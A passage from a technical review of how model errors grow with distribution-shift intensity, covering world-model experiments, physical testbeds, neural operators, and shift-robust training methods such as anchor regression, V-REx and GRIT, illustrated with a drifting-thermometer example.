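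Wang and colleagues created a graded shift by multiplying all three numbers in a rule by 1 + δ or 1 − δ, with δ between 0.05 and 0.5. No scaled rule was supposed to use a value from the training rules. Errors were small for small δ and grew as δ increased. Enlarging the numbers increased errors more than shrinking them did, because it produced more values outside the range the model had seen. The same δ is therefore a harder test when the numbers are enlarged. They describe a markedly nonlinear rise in errors on a logarithmic scale but no threshold at which the model suddenly fails.

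A further experiment withheld some of the 64 rules from training and tested the model on them. Errors grew with the ratio of withheld to trained rules and were larger at the second step of the sequence than at the first. Each ratio requires a newly trained model, so the ratio is not a shift intensity in the usual sense. A larger ratio also means that the model is trained on fewer rules, so the experiment changes both the model and the test.

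The accompanying theory tries to predict the shape of these curves from the model's smoothness. A function belongs to a Gevrey class if its derivatives of order n grow no faster than a constant times Rⁿ(n!)^s, for some R and some s of at least 1. Smaller s means a smoother function. If the test data lie at Wasserstein distance d from the training data, the theorem limits the mean squared error to

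6A² · exp(−C · d^(−1/(s+1)) · log(1/d)) + 3ε + 3L²d².

Here ε is the error on unshifted data, L is the Lipschitz constant of the correct answer as a function of the input, and A and C are positive constants.

The theorem cannot hold in this form for every smooth model. For example, a model's output could equal its input while the correct answer is always 0. If every training input is 0 and every test input is d, then ε and L are both 0 and the actual error is d². The first term of the bound shrinks faster than any power of d, so the bound is lower than the actual error when d is small enough. A very smooth function can still have a steep slope because smoothness only limits how the function bends.

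Wang and colleagues overlay curves from this formula on their measured errors and find a similar rise. They chose the constants to display the shape of the bound, and they call the bounds qualitative guides rather than predictive tools. Given the counterexample, the match only weakly supports the theory. The measured increase in error with δ does not depend on the theory, but it comes from one small model and artificial tasks. None of the shifts changes the wording of a question, so these experiments do not show how quickly a language model's errors grow as spelling mistakes or irrelevant sentences accumulate in a prompt.

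## Experiments in physical systems and simulators

A distribution shift in a physical system usually changes the correct answer, whereas adding snow to a photograph leaves the correct label unchanged. When a spring is made stiffer, for example, it oscillates faster, so a model has to change its prediction by the right amount to stay accurate.

Laboratory devices and simulators are well suited to measuring how model errors vary with shift intensity. The experimenter knows the true outcome at every intensity and can restart the system from the same initial conditions with only one cause changed, which gives a paired design. Shift intensity also has physical units, such as degrees or newtons per metre, so others can reproduce a setting. As with fog, however, errors can still look linear on one scale and curved on another.

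### Errors in the outcome and errors in the effect

Let Y(t) be the true outcome at intensity t and Z(t) the model's prediction. The whole-future error is the size of Z(t) − Y(t). *MultiEcho* pairs it with a second measure, the relative effect error:

e(t) = ‖[Z(t) − Z(0)] − [Y(t) − Y(0)]‖ / ‖Y(t) − Y(0)‖

The double bars denote the root mean square over the numbers that describe the outcome, such as the colour values of an image. The numerator, called the absolute effect error, is the distance between the predicted and true changes. It also equals the distance between the residuals at 0 and t.

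The two measures are related by a simple identity:

Z(t) − Y(t) = [Z(0) − Y(0)] + {[Z(t) − Z(0)] − [Y(t) − Y(0)]}.

The first bracket is an offset that is the same at every intensity. The part in braces is the error in the change the model predicts in response to the intervention. A model can have either error without the other.

In the running example, the second kind of error depends on what warms the room. Someone can raise the heating setting enough to warm it by t, or visitors can warm it by the same amount with their body heat, which is part of e.

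| Change | True effect on the room | Effect predicted by A | Effect predicted by B | Relative effect error of A | Relative effect error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating setting rises | t | t | t | 0 | 0 |
| Visitors warm the room | t | 0 | t/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Thermometer drifts | 0 | 0 | t/2 | undefined | undefined |

Predictor A has a flat risk curve under drift, but it captures none of the visitors' effect. Under drift the true effect is zero, so the relative error is undefined. The relative error also becomes unstable when the true effect is very small.

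### The heat experiment

*MultiEcho* tests world models, which are networks that learn from video to predict how a scene will continue. Each model receives 16 images of a simulated scene, and the researchers compare the first moment it predicts with the same moment in the simulation. In one set of experiments, they vary the stiffness of a spring, the gravity acting on a bouncing ball, and the thermal diffusivity of an object, which sets how fast heat spreads through it.

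Here t is the logarithm of the ratio of the new value to a reference value. The researchers used five sizes of change, upwards and downwards, around three reference values in each of 24 settings per scene. The increases ranged from 22% down to 1.3%, with t halved at each step. Five sizes are enough to plot a curve of error against t, though only over mild changes.

Two of the models predict an internal encoding of the scene instead of an image. C-JEPA encodes the scene as a handful of objects, and LeWM encodes it as 192 numbers. For these models, the true outcome is the encoded version of the simulator's next image. The table gives their results for heat.

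| | 22% change | 1.3% change |
|---|---|---|
| C-JEPA, whole-future error | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| C-JEPA, absolute effect error | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| LeWM, whole-future error | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| LeWM, absolute effect error | 0.005 | 0.0003 |

For both models, the effect error is about as large as the true effect of changing diffusivity. The ratio of the two stays between 1.03 and 1.12 for C-JEPA and between 0.97 and 1.06 for LeWM, in all three scenes and at every size of change. The whole-future error alone would suggest that diffusivity hardly matters to either model. The absolute effect error would make both models seem to respond almost perfectly to small changes, because the true effect is also small there.

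The offset is so large that it hides C-JEPA's wrong response. If the offset and the effect error point in unrelated directions, their squares add, so an offset of 0.417 and an effect error of 0.028 give a whole-future error of 0.418. C-JEPA's entire mistake about the largest change therefore adds only 0.001. Subtracting the offset reveals the mistake, but this requires the true future at t = 0, which a user would not have.

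In this experiment, t = 0 is a reference setting, not the training distribution. C-JEPA learned from videos of colliding objects and LeWM from a simulated robot arm, so the test inputs were already far from both models' training data before the diffusivity changed. That may explain part of the offset. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its authors state that they did not evaluate the strongest current systems.

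### What a relative error near 1 means

A model that does not respond at all has a relative effect error of exactly 1, but other failures give the same value. Let a be the size of the predicted effect divided by the size of the true one, and c the cosine of the angle between them. Expanding the square in the definition gives

e² = (a − 1)² + 2a(1 − c).

The first term measures the error in size, and the second measures the error in direction. An effect of the right size that points 60 degrees away from the true effect (a = 1, c = 0.5) also has a relative error of 1.

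At the smallest heat change, C-JEPA's response was a quarter of the right size and its direction was unrelated to the true effect (a = 0.25, c = 0.00). LeWM's response was about half the right size and only weakly aligned with the true effect (a = 0.47, c = 0.22). Rescaling LeWM's response to the best possible size would reduce its relative error only to about 0.98, because most of the error is in the direction.

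The models' input images contained the missing information. The researchers tried a simple rule that assumes the change visible in the last input image will persist. Its relative error was 0.80 in C-JEPA's code, 0.37 in LeWM's and 0.13 in the colours of the images.

### Effects smaller than the precision of the image

Cosmos is a much larger model that generates images. The researchers ran it once with an empty text prompt and once with a description of the scene and a setting that makes the output follow the description more closely. At the smallest heat change, its relative effect errors were 5.8 and 14.6 respectively, which look far worse than C-JEPA's.

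The true effect at that point is tiny, with a root mean square of 0.00025 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The table gives Cosmos's error as the true effect shrinks towards this value.

| | Empty prompt | Scene description |
|---|---|---|
| Level at which the absolute effect error stops falling | 0.00146 | 0.00359 |
| What remains after allowing one colour step per value | 0.00017 | 0.00175 |
| Change in the output when the same reference scene is rendered again | 0.00329 | 0.00532 |

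Once the absolute error stops falling, the relative error doubles each time the true effect halves, even though the images are no worse.

Part of the remaining error comes from rounding. Cosmos's images have 256 levels per colour, and rounding the true images to these levels changes their measured effect by 0.00033, which is more than the effect itself. Even a perfect prediction stored at this precision would have a relative error of 1.3. Rounding can change the difference between two images by at most one step per colour value. Allowing for a full step removes 88% of the error with the empty prompt and about half of it with the scene description, so these are the largest shares that rounding could explain.

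The rest resembles noise. Raising and lowering the diffusivity should change an image in nearly opposite ways, but 73% to 74% of Cosmos's squared error was the same for both. Independent noise of equal size in the reference, raised and lowered images would make that share 75%, because the noise in the reference image enters both comparisons. Rendering the same reference scene again also changed the output more than the smallest interventions did.

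The figures 5.8 and 14.6 are therefore poor evidence that Cosmos models heat incorrectly. At the largest change, the cosine between its response and the true effect was 0.90 with the empty prompt and 0.65 with the description. So Cosmos responded in roughly the right direction when the effect was large enough to measure, whereas C-JEPA's relative error was above 1 even then. A relative error at very small t should be reported with two controls, the score of a rounded copy of the truth and the variation between repeated runs at the same setting.

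### Regular responses that are still wrong

A model's response can vary smoothly with shift intensity and still be wrong. LeWM's response to changes in diffusivity was partly predictable but inaccurate. The researchers used its responses at three diffusivities to predict its response at others. For the smallest change, the prediction error was 56% of the size of LeWM's response, and straight-line interpolation did equally well. LeWM's response had an error of 101% as a prediction of the true physical effect.

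Averaging can make a model's responses look more orderly than they are. In a wider sweep over ten diffusivities, the correlation between differences in diffusivity and differences in C-JEPA's response was 0.86 after averaging the responses over 24 settings, but only 0.19 within a typical setting. Averaging had removed 92% of the squared differences between the responses, so a curve for the average scene would be a poor guide to any single scene.

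The results also depend on when errors are measured. When the researchers estimated a ball's bounciness from the image of its second contact with the ground, they did slightly worse than if they had always guessed the average. Their estimate from the next image explained 97% of the variation in bounciness. If a tester had measured errors only at the moment of contact, bounciness would have seemed to have almost no effect on the outcome.

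A simulator can also hide the property that varies. In one experiment, the researchers gave soft bodies identical positions and velocities but different internal damping, so only the earlier images revealed how each would move next. A readout from those images explained 82% of the variation in the later motion. A similar readout from C-JEPA's output explained none of it, and one from another world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, explained 34%.

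### Shifts in a light tunnel

Experiments on real devices don't depend on how closely a simulator resembles the world. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two small computer-controlled laboratories, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. The light tunnel has an adjustable red, green and blue light source at one end, two polarizing filters that motors turn to let more or less light through, and light sensors before, between and behind the filters. The experimenter can set 32 of its 41 numerical and categorical variables.

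In one task, linear regressions predict the reading of the first light sensor. The smallest model always predicts the training average. The next uses only the red, green and blue settings, which are the causes of the reading. Larger models add other measurements from the tunnel. The researchers then changed the light source, the settings of the other sensors or the angle of a filter, and measured the mean absolute error under each change.

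The model with only the causal inputs was the most stable across all these environments. Models with more inputs were more accurate on the training distribution, but they did worse wherever an intervention affected one of the extra inputs, directly or indirectly. For instance, the reading from a sensor behind the filters normally rises and falls with the lamp's brightness, so it is informative until someone turns a filter. Predictors A and B differ in the same way, but the relationships here come from a physical apparatus instead of an assumed equation.

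The model that always predicts the average ignores all inputs, so its error stayed constant except when the researchers changed the light source itself.

Neural networks in the other two tasks also lost accuracy. One network had to infer the position of a hatch in the wind tunnel from a curve of air pressure. It could fail when the barometer took more samples per reading, even though this barely changed the curve. The visible size of a change is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it affects a network.

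These tasks compare separate environments rather than graded steps of one intervention, so they can show how much error differs between environments but not how it varies with the intensity of a shift. Researchers could use the apparatus to measure that variation, since its motors can turn the filters to any chosen angle.

The advantage of causal inputs depends on the size of the shift. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) notes that in realistic benchmarks, ordinary training on all inputs often beats methods built on stable relationships. The available data may not be enough to identify which inputs have a stable relationship with the outcome, and those inputs alone may predict poorly.

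They also study how many labelled examples from the shifted distribution a user needs to choose between candidate models. The number is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in risk. In the thermometer example, B's risk exceeds A's by 1.75 at a drift of 3 but by only 0.06 at a drift of 1.5. By this rule, choosing reliably at the smaller drift takes about 28 times as many rooms, although a wrong choice there also increases risk by much less.

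### A material in two climates

In the light tunnel, an experimenter intervenes on a model's inputs after training. In *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, Kraus (2026) asks whether interventions during training help. The study simulates a square plate with a hole, made of a polymer-like material that responds to temperature and moisture. An algorithm is given 13 possible effects, eight of which are real. It uses the plate's deformation and the force the plate exerts to infer which effects are real and estimate their strength.

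Each training set contains four tests. In the observational set, temperature and moisture vary together as they might outdoors, with warm air always dry (correlation −0.998). In the interventional set, a simulated climate chamber changes one while holding the average of the other at its reference level. Kraus then used the learned models to predict the force in two new climates. The table gives the mean error over five runs, with the range in brackets.

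| Training data | Hot and dry | Hot and humid |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 3.6% (2.8–4.0%) | 16.9% (9.0–41.5%) |
| Interventional | 1.3% (1.0–1.9%) | 2.0% (1.6–3.1%) |

Thermal expansion and swelling illustrate why the observational models fail. In Kraus's units, the material expands by 1.4 per unit of temperature and by 2.0 per unit of moisture. In the observational data, moisture is about −0.8 times temperature, so only the combined effect is visible, which is 1.4 − 0.8 × 2.0 = −0.2 per unit of temperature. Coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5 would fit these data equally well because they also give −0.2. But in the hot and humid climate, where both variables are 0.8, those coefficients predict an expansion of 2.00, which is 26% below the true value of 2.72.

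Over ten runs with observational data, the estimates of the two coefficients had standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.35, although their combined effect was −0.19, close to the true value. With interventional data, the standard deviations were about 0.01. Models that kept all 13 possible effects still had a mean error of 13.9% in the hot and humid climate, so the failure came from the data rather than the selection of effects.

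The study tests only two climates, so it can measure the difference in error between them but cannot show whether error grows steadily with moisture or jumps at some level. The humid climate is also hotter, at 16 degrees above the reference temperature instead of 12, so moisture is not the only difference. A third climate could reveal that the error does not grow linearly, but finding a threshold would take more than three.

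Kraus varied the correlation in the training data in steps. As the correlation fell from 0.998 to 0.698, the algorithm went from misattributing an average of 1.2 temperature and moisture effects per run to misattributing none. Other errors remained, and no run in the three less correlated designs recovered exactly the right set of effects. Because this sweep varies the training design, it does not trace a risk curve.

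Four of the five interventional models predicted force accurately but underestimated the average damage to the plate by 23% to 29% in the humid climate, so a flat error curve for a measured quantity does not guarantee a flat one for a hidden quantity. When Kraus tripled the measurement noise, the algorithm did not find the right set of effects in any run with either kind of training data. A real material would probably be harder to model, because the algorithm used equations of the same form as those that generated the data.

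### Stress tests of learned equation solvers

A neural operator learns from examples to solve known physical equations quickly. Given a pattern of heat sources, for instance, it returns the temperature everywhere. Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, trained 750 neural operators, 50 for each combination of three designs and five equations. The tests changed the equations' parameters, the conditions at the boundary or final time, the grid resolution, the number of time steps, or the input.

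The main score, a degradation factor, is the worst error over a set of test settings divided by the error without shift. Shikhman may have tested several intensities, but a single number cannot show where the error began to rise.

Fourier neural operators, which process the input as a sum of waves, had the lowest error on all five equations before any shift. But on the Poisson equation, which can describe steady temperatures, they degraded the most when Shikhman disturbed the input or changed the resolution. Convolutional operators, which combine neighbouring points, started with the highest error and hardly degraded.

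This reversal applies to degradation and may not apply to accuracy, because the degradation factor, like the relative corruption error for images, can make models that started with high error look robust. An error that rises from 1% to 4% gives a factor of 4, while one that rises from 10% to 15% gives a factor of only 1.5.

Degradation also depended on the equation. For the Black–Scholes equation, which prices financial options, the hardest test for one design was an unfamiliar type of payoff. Convolutional operators failed badly on it, while DeepONet, which encodes the input function and the location separately, held up best despite having the highest unshifted error. Payoff types have no natural order, so this comparison can show a gap between shifted and unshifted error but not how error changes with the intensity of the shift.

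For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, changes in viscosity did little harm, but all three designs became less accurate when they had to predict many steps ahead, using each prediction as the input for the next. The number of steps serves as a shift intensity, and accuracy on a single step is a poor predictor of how error grows with that number. If a solver adds an error of 1% at every step, the total after 20 steps is 57% when each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%, but 9% when each step shrinks it by 10%.

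### Predicting the error from the input's spectrum

For one class of solvers, the error under shift can be calculated without knowing the true solution. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, do this for the Poisson equation on a fixed shape. They split the input into wave patterns, where each pattern i has an amplitude fᵢ and a number λᵢ that is larger for finer patterns. The exact solution divides each amplitude by λᵢ, while their model multiplies it by a learned value h(λᵢ).

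The error in each pattern is therefore (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))fᵢ. Dong and Cheng measure error by the gradient of the solution, which gives each squared term the weight λᵢ:

squared error = Σ λᵢ (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² fᵢ².

Everything on the right-hand side is known before anyone solves the equation. The values λᵢ depend only on the shape, h is the trained model, and the amplitudes come from the input.

A case with two patterns shows how this yields a whole risk curve. Let the coarse pattern have λ = 1 and the fine one λ = 100, and suppose the learned value is off by 0.01 for both. The fine pattern's squared error is then 0.01 per unit of squared amplitude, compared with 0.0001 for the coarse one. If a share t of an input's squared amplitude lies in the fine pattern and the total is 1, the squared error is

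R(t) = 0.0001 + 0.0099t.

Shifting half of the squared amplitude to the fine pattern multiplies the squared error by about 50. A score that averages the model's errors over all patterns would be the same at every t, so it would not show this rise.

Dong and Cheng tested the idea with no shift, a shift among the frequencies covered in training, added frequencies outside that range, and a combination of shifts. Their score for each individual input consistently predicted the error, while scores that did not depend on the input could be misleading. Since the formula is exact for this kind of model, the agreement mainly confirms that they can compute the score accurately in practice.

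The method works only if the model treats each wave pattern separately, which the three designs in Shikhman's tests need not do. It also assumes that the shape and the equation stay fixed. If the shift changes the shape or the heat-conducting material, the patterns and their λ values also change, and a calculation based on the old ones no longer applies.

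## Training with a penalty on sensitivity

Predictor A ignores the thermometer, and predictor B gives its reading a weight of one half. Between them lies a family of predictors that give the reading a weight b and the heating setting a weight 1 − b. Their residual is

(1 − b)e − bu − bt,

so their residual sensitivity has size b, and their risk is

R(t) = (1 − b)² + b² + b²t².

Suppose the training data come from many thermometers whose drifts have mean 0 and variance 1, and an engineer has recorded each drift. To limit the sensitivity, the engineer can add a penalty to the risk without drift and minimise

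(1 − b)² + b² + γb².

The penalty weight γ sets how much squared sensitivity counts. The derivative with respect to b is −2(1 − b) + 2b + 2γb, which is zero at b = 1/(2 + γ).

| γ | Weight b | Risk at t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (predictor B) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
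| infinite (predictor A) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 2 the risk is 0.625 + t²/16. This is lower than B's risk for drifts above 0.82 and lower than A's for drifts below 2.45.

The penalised loss is also a worst-case risk. The risk rises with t², so over all drifts with t² ≤ γ it is largest at t² = γ, where it equals the penalised loss, (1 − b)² + b² + γb². Choosing γ therefore means choosing the largest drift to prepare for. At γ = 2, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.75 at b = 0.25, so no other weight gives a lower worst-case risk over drifts up to 1.41.

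Flattening the curve raises the risk without drift slowly at first and then faster, because that risk equals 0.5 + 2(0.5 − b)². A small step away from B, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.45, raises the risk by 1% but reduces the coefficient of t² by 19%. Going from γ = 5 to an infinite γ raises the risk from 0.76 to 1 and removes only the remaining coefficient of 0.02. More generally, any model at a smooth minimum of its average loss can move a short distance with almost no increase in that loss, and the move usually changes its sensitivity by much more.

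### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) proves the same equality for linear models with any number of inputs. An anchor is a variable, such as the drift, the date or an experimental batch, that affects the data but isn't affected by any of the other variables. The training data must include the anchors, but the finished predictor doesn't need them.

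The method splits each residual into the part that a linear regression on the anchors can predict and the rest. It then minimises

mean square of the rest + γ · mean square of the predictable part.

For the thermometer, the predictable part is −bt, whose mean square is b², and the rest is (1 − b)e − bu. The sum is the penalised loss above.

The theorem states that, for any choice of weights, this sum equals the largest risk over a set of shifts. If the anchors A enter the equations of the system as MA, where M is a matrix of coefficients, the set contains every shift v with

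vvᵀ ≤ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ,

where "≤" means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In words, the protected shifts push the variables in the directions in which the anchors pushed them during training, and their squared size is at most γ times the training average.

The proof assumes that the inputs, the outcome and any hidden variables depend on one another linearly. It also assumes that a shift only adds to these variables, that the anchors are independent of the noise, and that the coefficients and the noise stay the same after the shift. Nothing has to be normally distributed, and the anchors may influence the outcome directly, which the classical method of instrumental variables does not allow.

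Three values of γ give familiar methods. At γ = 0, the method removes everything the anchors explain before fitting, which gives no protection against shifts. At γ = 1, it is ordinary least squares on the pooled training data, which therefore already has a worst-case guarantee for shifts as large as those in training. As γ tends to infinity, the method approaches two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variables estimate, in which the anchors can no longer predict the residual. In the thermometer example, the three values give B, the predictor with b = 1/3, and A, respectively.

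To compute the weights, the user multiplies the anchor-related part of every variable by √γ, leaves the rest unchanged and runs ordinary least squares on the result. The scaling exaggerates the shifts in the training data.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an example with a hidden cause H. The anchor is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the input is X = anchor + H + noise, and the outcome is Y = X + 2H + noise, where H and both noises have variance 1. After training, X shifts by t. The risks can be calculated from these equations.

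| γ | Weight on X | Risk when X shifts by t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 + t² |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 + 0.44t² |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 + 0.08t² |
| infinite | 1 | 5 |

The true effect of X on Y is 1, but a predictor that uses this weight has the lowest risk of the four only for shifts beyond 3.46. The predictor with γ = 5 has the smallest possible worst-case risk for shifts up to 2.24 (the square root of 5). The risk curves extend well past the shifts of size 1 in the training data, and this extrapolation is exact because the example is linear by construction. If a thermometer began to stick or jump at large drifts, the guarantee would fail, and nothing in the training data would reveal the problem.

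If the weights at γ = 0 and at infinite γ agree, so do all the weights in between, and there is no trade-off to make. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in this case, under a further condition that can be checked from the data, the risk stays constant under every shift in the protected directions. Comparing the two extremes is therefore an easy first test. For the thermometer, the two weights are 0.5 and 0, so keeping the risk constant involves a trade-off.

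### Protection in one direction can expose another

The penalty lowers sensitivity only to the kind of shift that the anchors represent. Suppose the thermometer stays accurate, but visitors warm every room by s. The residual becomes (1 − b)(e + s) − bu, and the risk is

(1 − b)² + b² + (1 − b)²s².

The coefficient of s² is 0.25 for B, 0.56 at γ = 2, and 1 for A, which does not account for the visitors' warmth at all. Guarding against drift with γ = 2 therefore more than doubles the extra risk from visitors compared with B.

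Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the shift acts on a hidden cause of both the input and the outcome. The predictor with the true causal weight had a larger error than ordinary least squares and anchor regression at every intensity they plotted. A flat error curve under one intervention is therefore no evidence that the curve will be flat under another, so a sweep that tests a penalised model should include some shifts the penalty did not target.

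### Choosing the penalty weight

Each thermometer's risk depends on its drift. If the inputs, the outcome and the anchors are jointly normal, the engineer can choose γ to minimise the risk level that a fraction α of thermometers stay below. This γ is the α-quantile of the distribution of t², which is chi-squared with one degree of freedom. For α = 0.95, γ is 3.84, while γ = 2 corresponds to α = 0.84.

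Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on this formula with real data, which are rarely normal, and recommend cross-validation instead. The user picks a quantile, such as 90%, and divides the data so that no value of the anchor appears in both the training and test parts. The user then tries several values of γ and keeps the one with the lowest error at that quantile in the test parts. This works only if future shifts resemble the differences between the anchor values already observed.

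One test of anchor regression used 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the date as the anchor. The best γ was about 0.35 for the 5% quantile of the daily errors and about 2 for the 90% quantile, where the chi-squared formula would give 2.7. At the 90% quantile, anchor regression's error was 10% lower than that of ordinary least squares. As γ grew, the errors on the worst days fell and the errors on the best days rose slightly.

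That pattern matches the theory, but the gain is probably slightly overstated, because the experiment used the same held-out days to choose γ and to measure the improvement. The experiment also doesn't measure shift intensity. Days differ in many ways at once, so it is impossible to tell how far a bad day lay outside the range of the training days. The experiment therefore produces a distribution of errors over days rather than a risk curve.

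A second experiment used gene activity in 13 human tissues to test which associations between genes found in one tissue recur in another. The researchers ranked associations by the smallest weight that anchor regression gave them as γ went from 0 to 1. The top-ranked associations recurred more often than those from the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero. In the same data, a lasso model explained on average 37% of the variance on fresh samples from its own tissue but did slightly worse than a constant guess in other tissues, so the shift was severe. The experiment did not measure how much of that loss in accuracy a penalty could prevent.

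### When the record of the shift is itself noisy

Engineers rarely know a thermometer's drift exactly. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) show in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* that the method still has a worst-case guarantee when the training data contain only a noisy measurement of the anchor, but the guarantee covers a smaller range of shifts.

Suppose the recorded drift is W = t + error, where the error also has variance 1. Half of the variance in W then comes from the drift, so its reliability is 0.5. A regression of the residual on W finds only part of the true dependence, and the predictable part has mean square b²/2 instead of b². In general, the guarantee covers

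t² ≤ 1 + (γ − 1) · reliability.

With γ = 2, the engineer believes the predictor is ready for t² up to 2, but the true limit is 1.5. With γ = 5, the true limit is 3 instead of 5.

If the engineer knew the reliability, they could raise γ to compensate, but they cannot determine the reliability from the inputs, the outcomes and W alone. When several variables shift and their records are unequally noisy, a single larger γ also protects too much in some directions, which needlessly reduces accuracy.

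A second record, Z, with its own independent error solves the problem. Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty with

E[residual · W] · E[residual · Z] / E[W · Z].

Each factor in the numerator equals −b. The denominator equals 1, the variance of the true drift, because the two errors are unrelated and average out. The penalty is therefore b² again, which restores the full range of protection. Both records have to respond to every way the system can shift, because the penalty offers no protection against a change that neither record reflects.

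### Penalties on weights and derivatives

Anchor regression penalises residuals that depend on a recorded cause. Other methods penalise different quantities, but some of them reduce to the same formula in the thermometer example.

Ridge regression adds a penalty of γ times the sum of all squared weights. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that the resulting objective is also a worst-case risk, when every input picks up new independent noise with a variance of up to γ. This is a poor match for drift, which affects only one input. Fitted to undrifted data with γ = 2, ridge regression gives the heating setting a weight of 0.21 and the reading a weight of 0.36. Its risk is 0.72 + 0.13t², compared with 0.625 + 0.0625t² when the penalty applies to the reading alone. The ridge predictor is worse at every drift because it also shrinks the weight of the heating setting, which never shifts.

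In tangent propagation, which Patrice Simard and colleagues introduced in 1992, the designer chooses a transformation that should not change the answer, such as a slight rotation of a handwritten digit. Training penalises the squared derivative of the network's output with respect to the rotation angle, measured at zero rotation. For the thermometer this derivative is b, so the penalty is again γb². The method needs no shifted data, because the designer supplies the direction of the shift. But it controls the slope only at t = 0. Although this controls a linear predictor's slope everywhere, a network's output can be flat near the original digit and change abruptly at a larger angle.

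### Penalising differences in risk

V-REx, which David Krueger and colleagues published in 2021, trains on data divided into groups called environments. It adds the variance of the risks across environments to the average loss, which favours models that perform equally well in all of them. However, equal risk is not the same as low sensitivity, and two small cases show how much they can differ.

In one case, half of the thermometers read 1 too high and the other half read 1 too low. Both groups have the same risk, (1 − b)² + 2b², for every b. The variance in risk between the groups is therefore zero, so the penalty has no effect and training returns b = 1/3 at any penalty weight. Anchor regression detects the drift because the average residual is −b in the first group and b in the second.

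In the other case no thermometer drifts, but heat loss is more erratic in some buildings, so e has variance 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. Predictor A therefore has risks of 1 and 2. V-REx penalises this difference even though A makes the best use of the heating setting in both environments. For a general b, the risks differ by (1 − b)², which is zero only at b = 1, so with a large penalty weight, training approaches the predictor that repeats the thermometer reading.

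That predictor is a sensible choice if the next building has even more erratic heat loss, but it is the worst of the family if the thermometers start to drift, with a risk of 1 + t², or 10 at a drift of 3. A penalty on differences in risk prepares the model for the kind of difference present in training, and part of that difference may come from noise that no model can predict. Anchor regression avoids this mistake because A's average residual is zero in both buildings.

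### Removing unstable directions

The designer can also show the learner what to ignore. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of examples that share the relevant content and differ in something irrelevant, such as the same bird in front of two backgrounds. A common approach penalizes the squared difference between the two predictions. For a room measured with and without drift, the inputs differ only in the reading, so this penalty is proportional to b² and has the same effect as γb².

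Real pairs are less tidy. If the heating setting also changes a little between the two measurements, the penalty shrinks the weight on the heating setting as well, much as ridge regression does. GRIT handles this by separating the choice of directions from the fitting of the model:

1. A pretrained network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the method takes the difference in features within each pair.
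2. It computes the covariance matrix of these differences and finds the r directions in which they vary most.
3. It removes those directions from the features of all training and test examples.
4. It fits an ordinary predictor to the remaining features.

Small random differences between the members of a pair do no harm as long as the unwanted variation is larger and can be distinguished from them. With r = 1 and enough pairs of thermometer readings, GRIT removes the reading and yields predictor A. It has no setting that corresponds to γ = 2, because the user chooses how many directions to remove, whereas a penalty weight controls how strongly training discourages their use.

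The accompanying theorem bounds the risk on shifted data, for the loss used in logistic regression, by a sum of three terms. They are the risk on the training distribution, a term for changes in how common different values of the stable features are, and a term of at most

ρ · s,

where ρ is the size of the shift in the unstable directions and s is the length of the part of the weight vector that lies in those directions. This resembles the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound, but only the unstable directions count. Deployment determines ρ, and training can reduce s. The other two terms limit what this achieves. Removing directions can raise the training risk, because an unstable feature may be a useful one while it lasts, and pairs give no protection against a change in the stable features. (For the thermometer, this would be a winter in which everyone turns the heating up.)

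Under the theorem's assumptions about noise, the error in the estimated unstable directions falls in proportion to 1/√k for k pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. The variety of the pairs also matters, because a thousand pairs that differ only in the background give no information about other misleading cues.

Bai and colleagues tested GRIT on coloured digits and on birds with misleading backgrounds. It raised average accuracy on shifted data for each of eight training methods, and it beat the penalty on paired predictions in 15 of 16 comparisons. On pictures of cars with two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object, training with both kinds of pair gave higher accuracy on the worst-off group than training with either kind alone. This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters. But accuracy on a shifted test set gives only one point on the curve of error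 against shift intensity, so it can't show whether GRIT flattens the curve everywhere or mainly helps once the cue becomes misleading.

### Preparing for every shift of a given size

All these methods require the kind of shift to be specified or learned, whereas distributionally robust training requires only the size of the shift. It minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance r of the training data.

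Covering every kind of shift makes the method much more cautious. Suppose each thermometer reading may change separately, with a root-mean-square change of up to r. The worst root-mean-square residual is then

√((1 − b)² + b²) + br.

At r = 0.5 the best weight is 0.31, and for any r of 1 or more it is 0. An engineer who prepares for arbitrary changes of size 1 therefore gets predictor A and a risk of 1. If a common drift of size 1 actually occurs, B has a risk of 0.75 and the predictor with γ = 1 has a risk of 0.67.

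Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse this cost for a particular shifted distribution, where most earlier theory dealt with the worst case or with no shift at all. They bound the excess loss on the shifted data by

L · (distance from the shifted distribution to the nearest one covered) + C(r) + an error term that does not depend on r.

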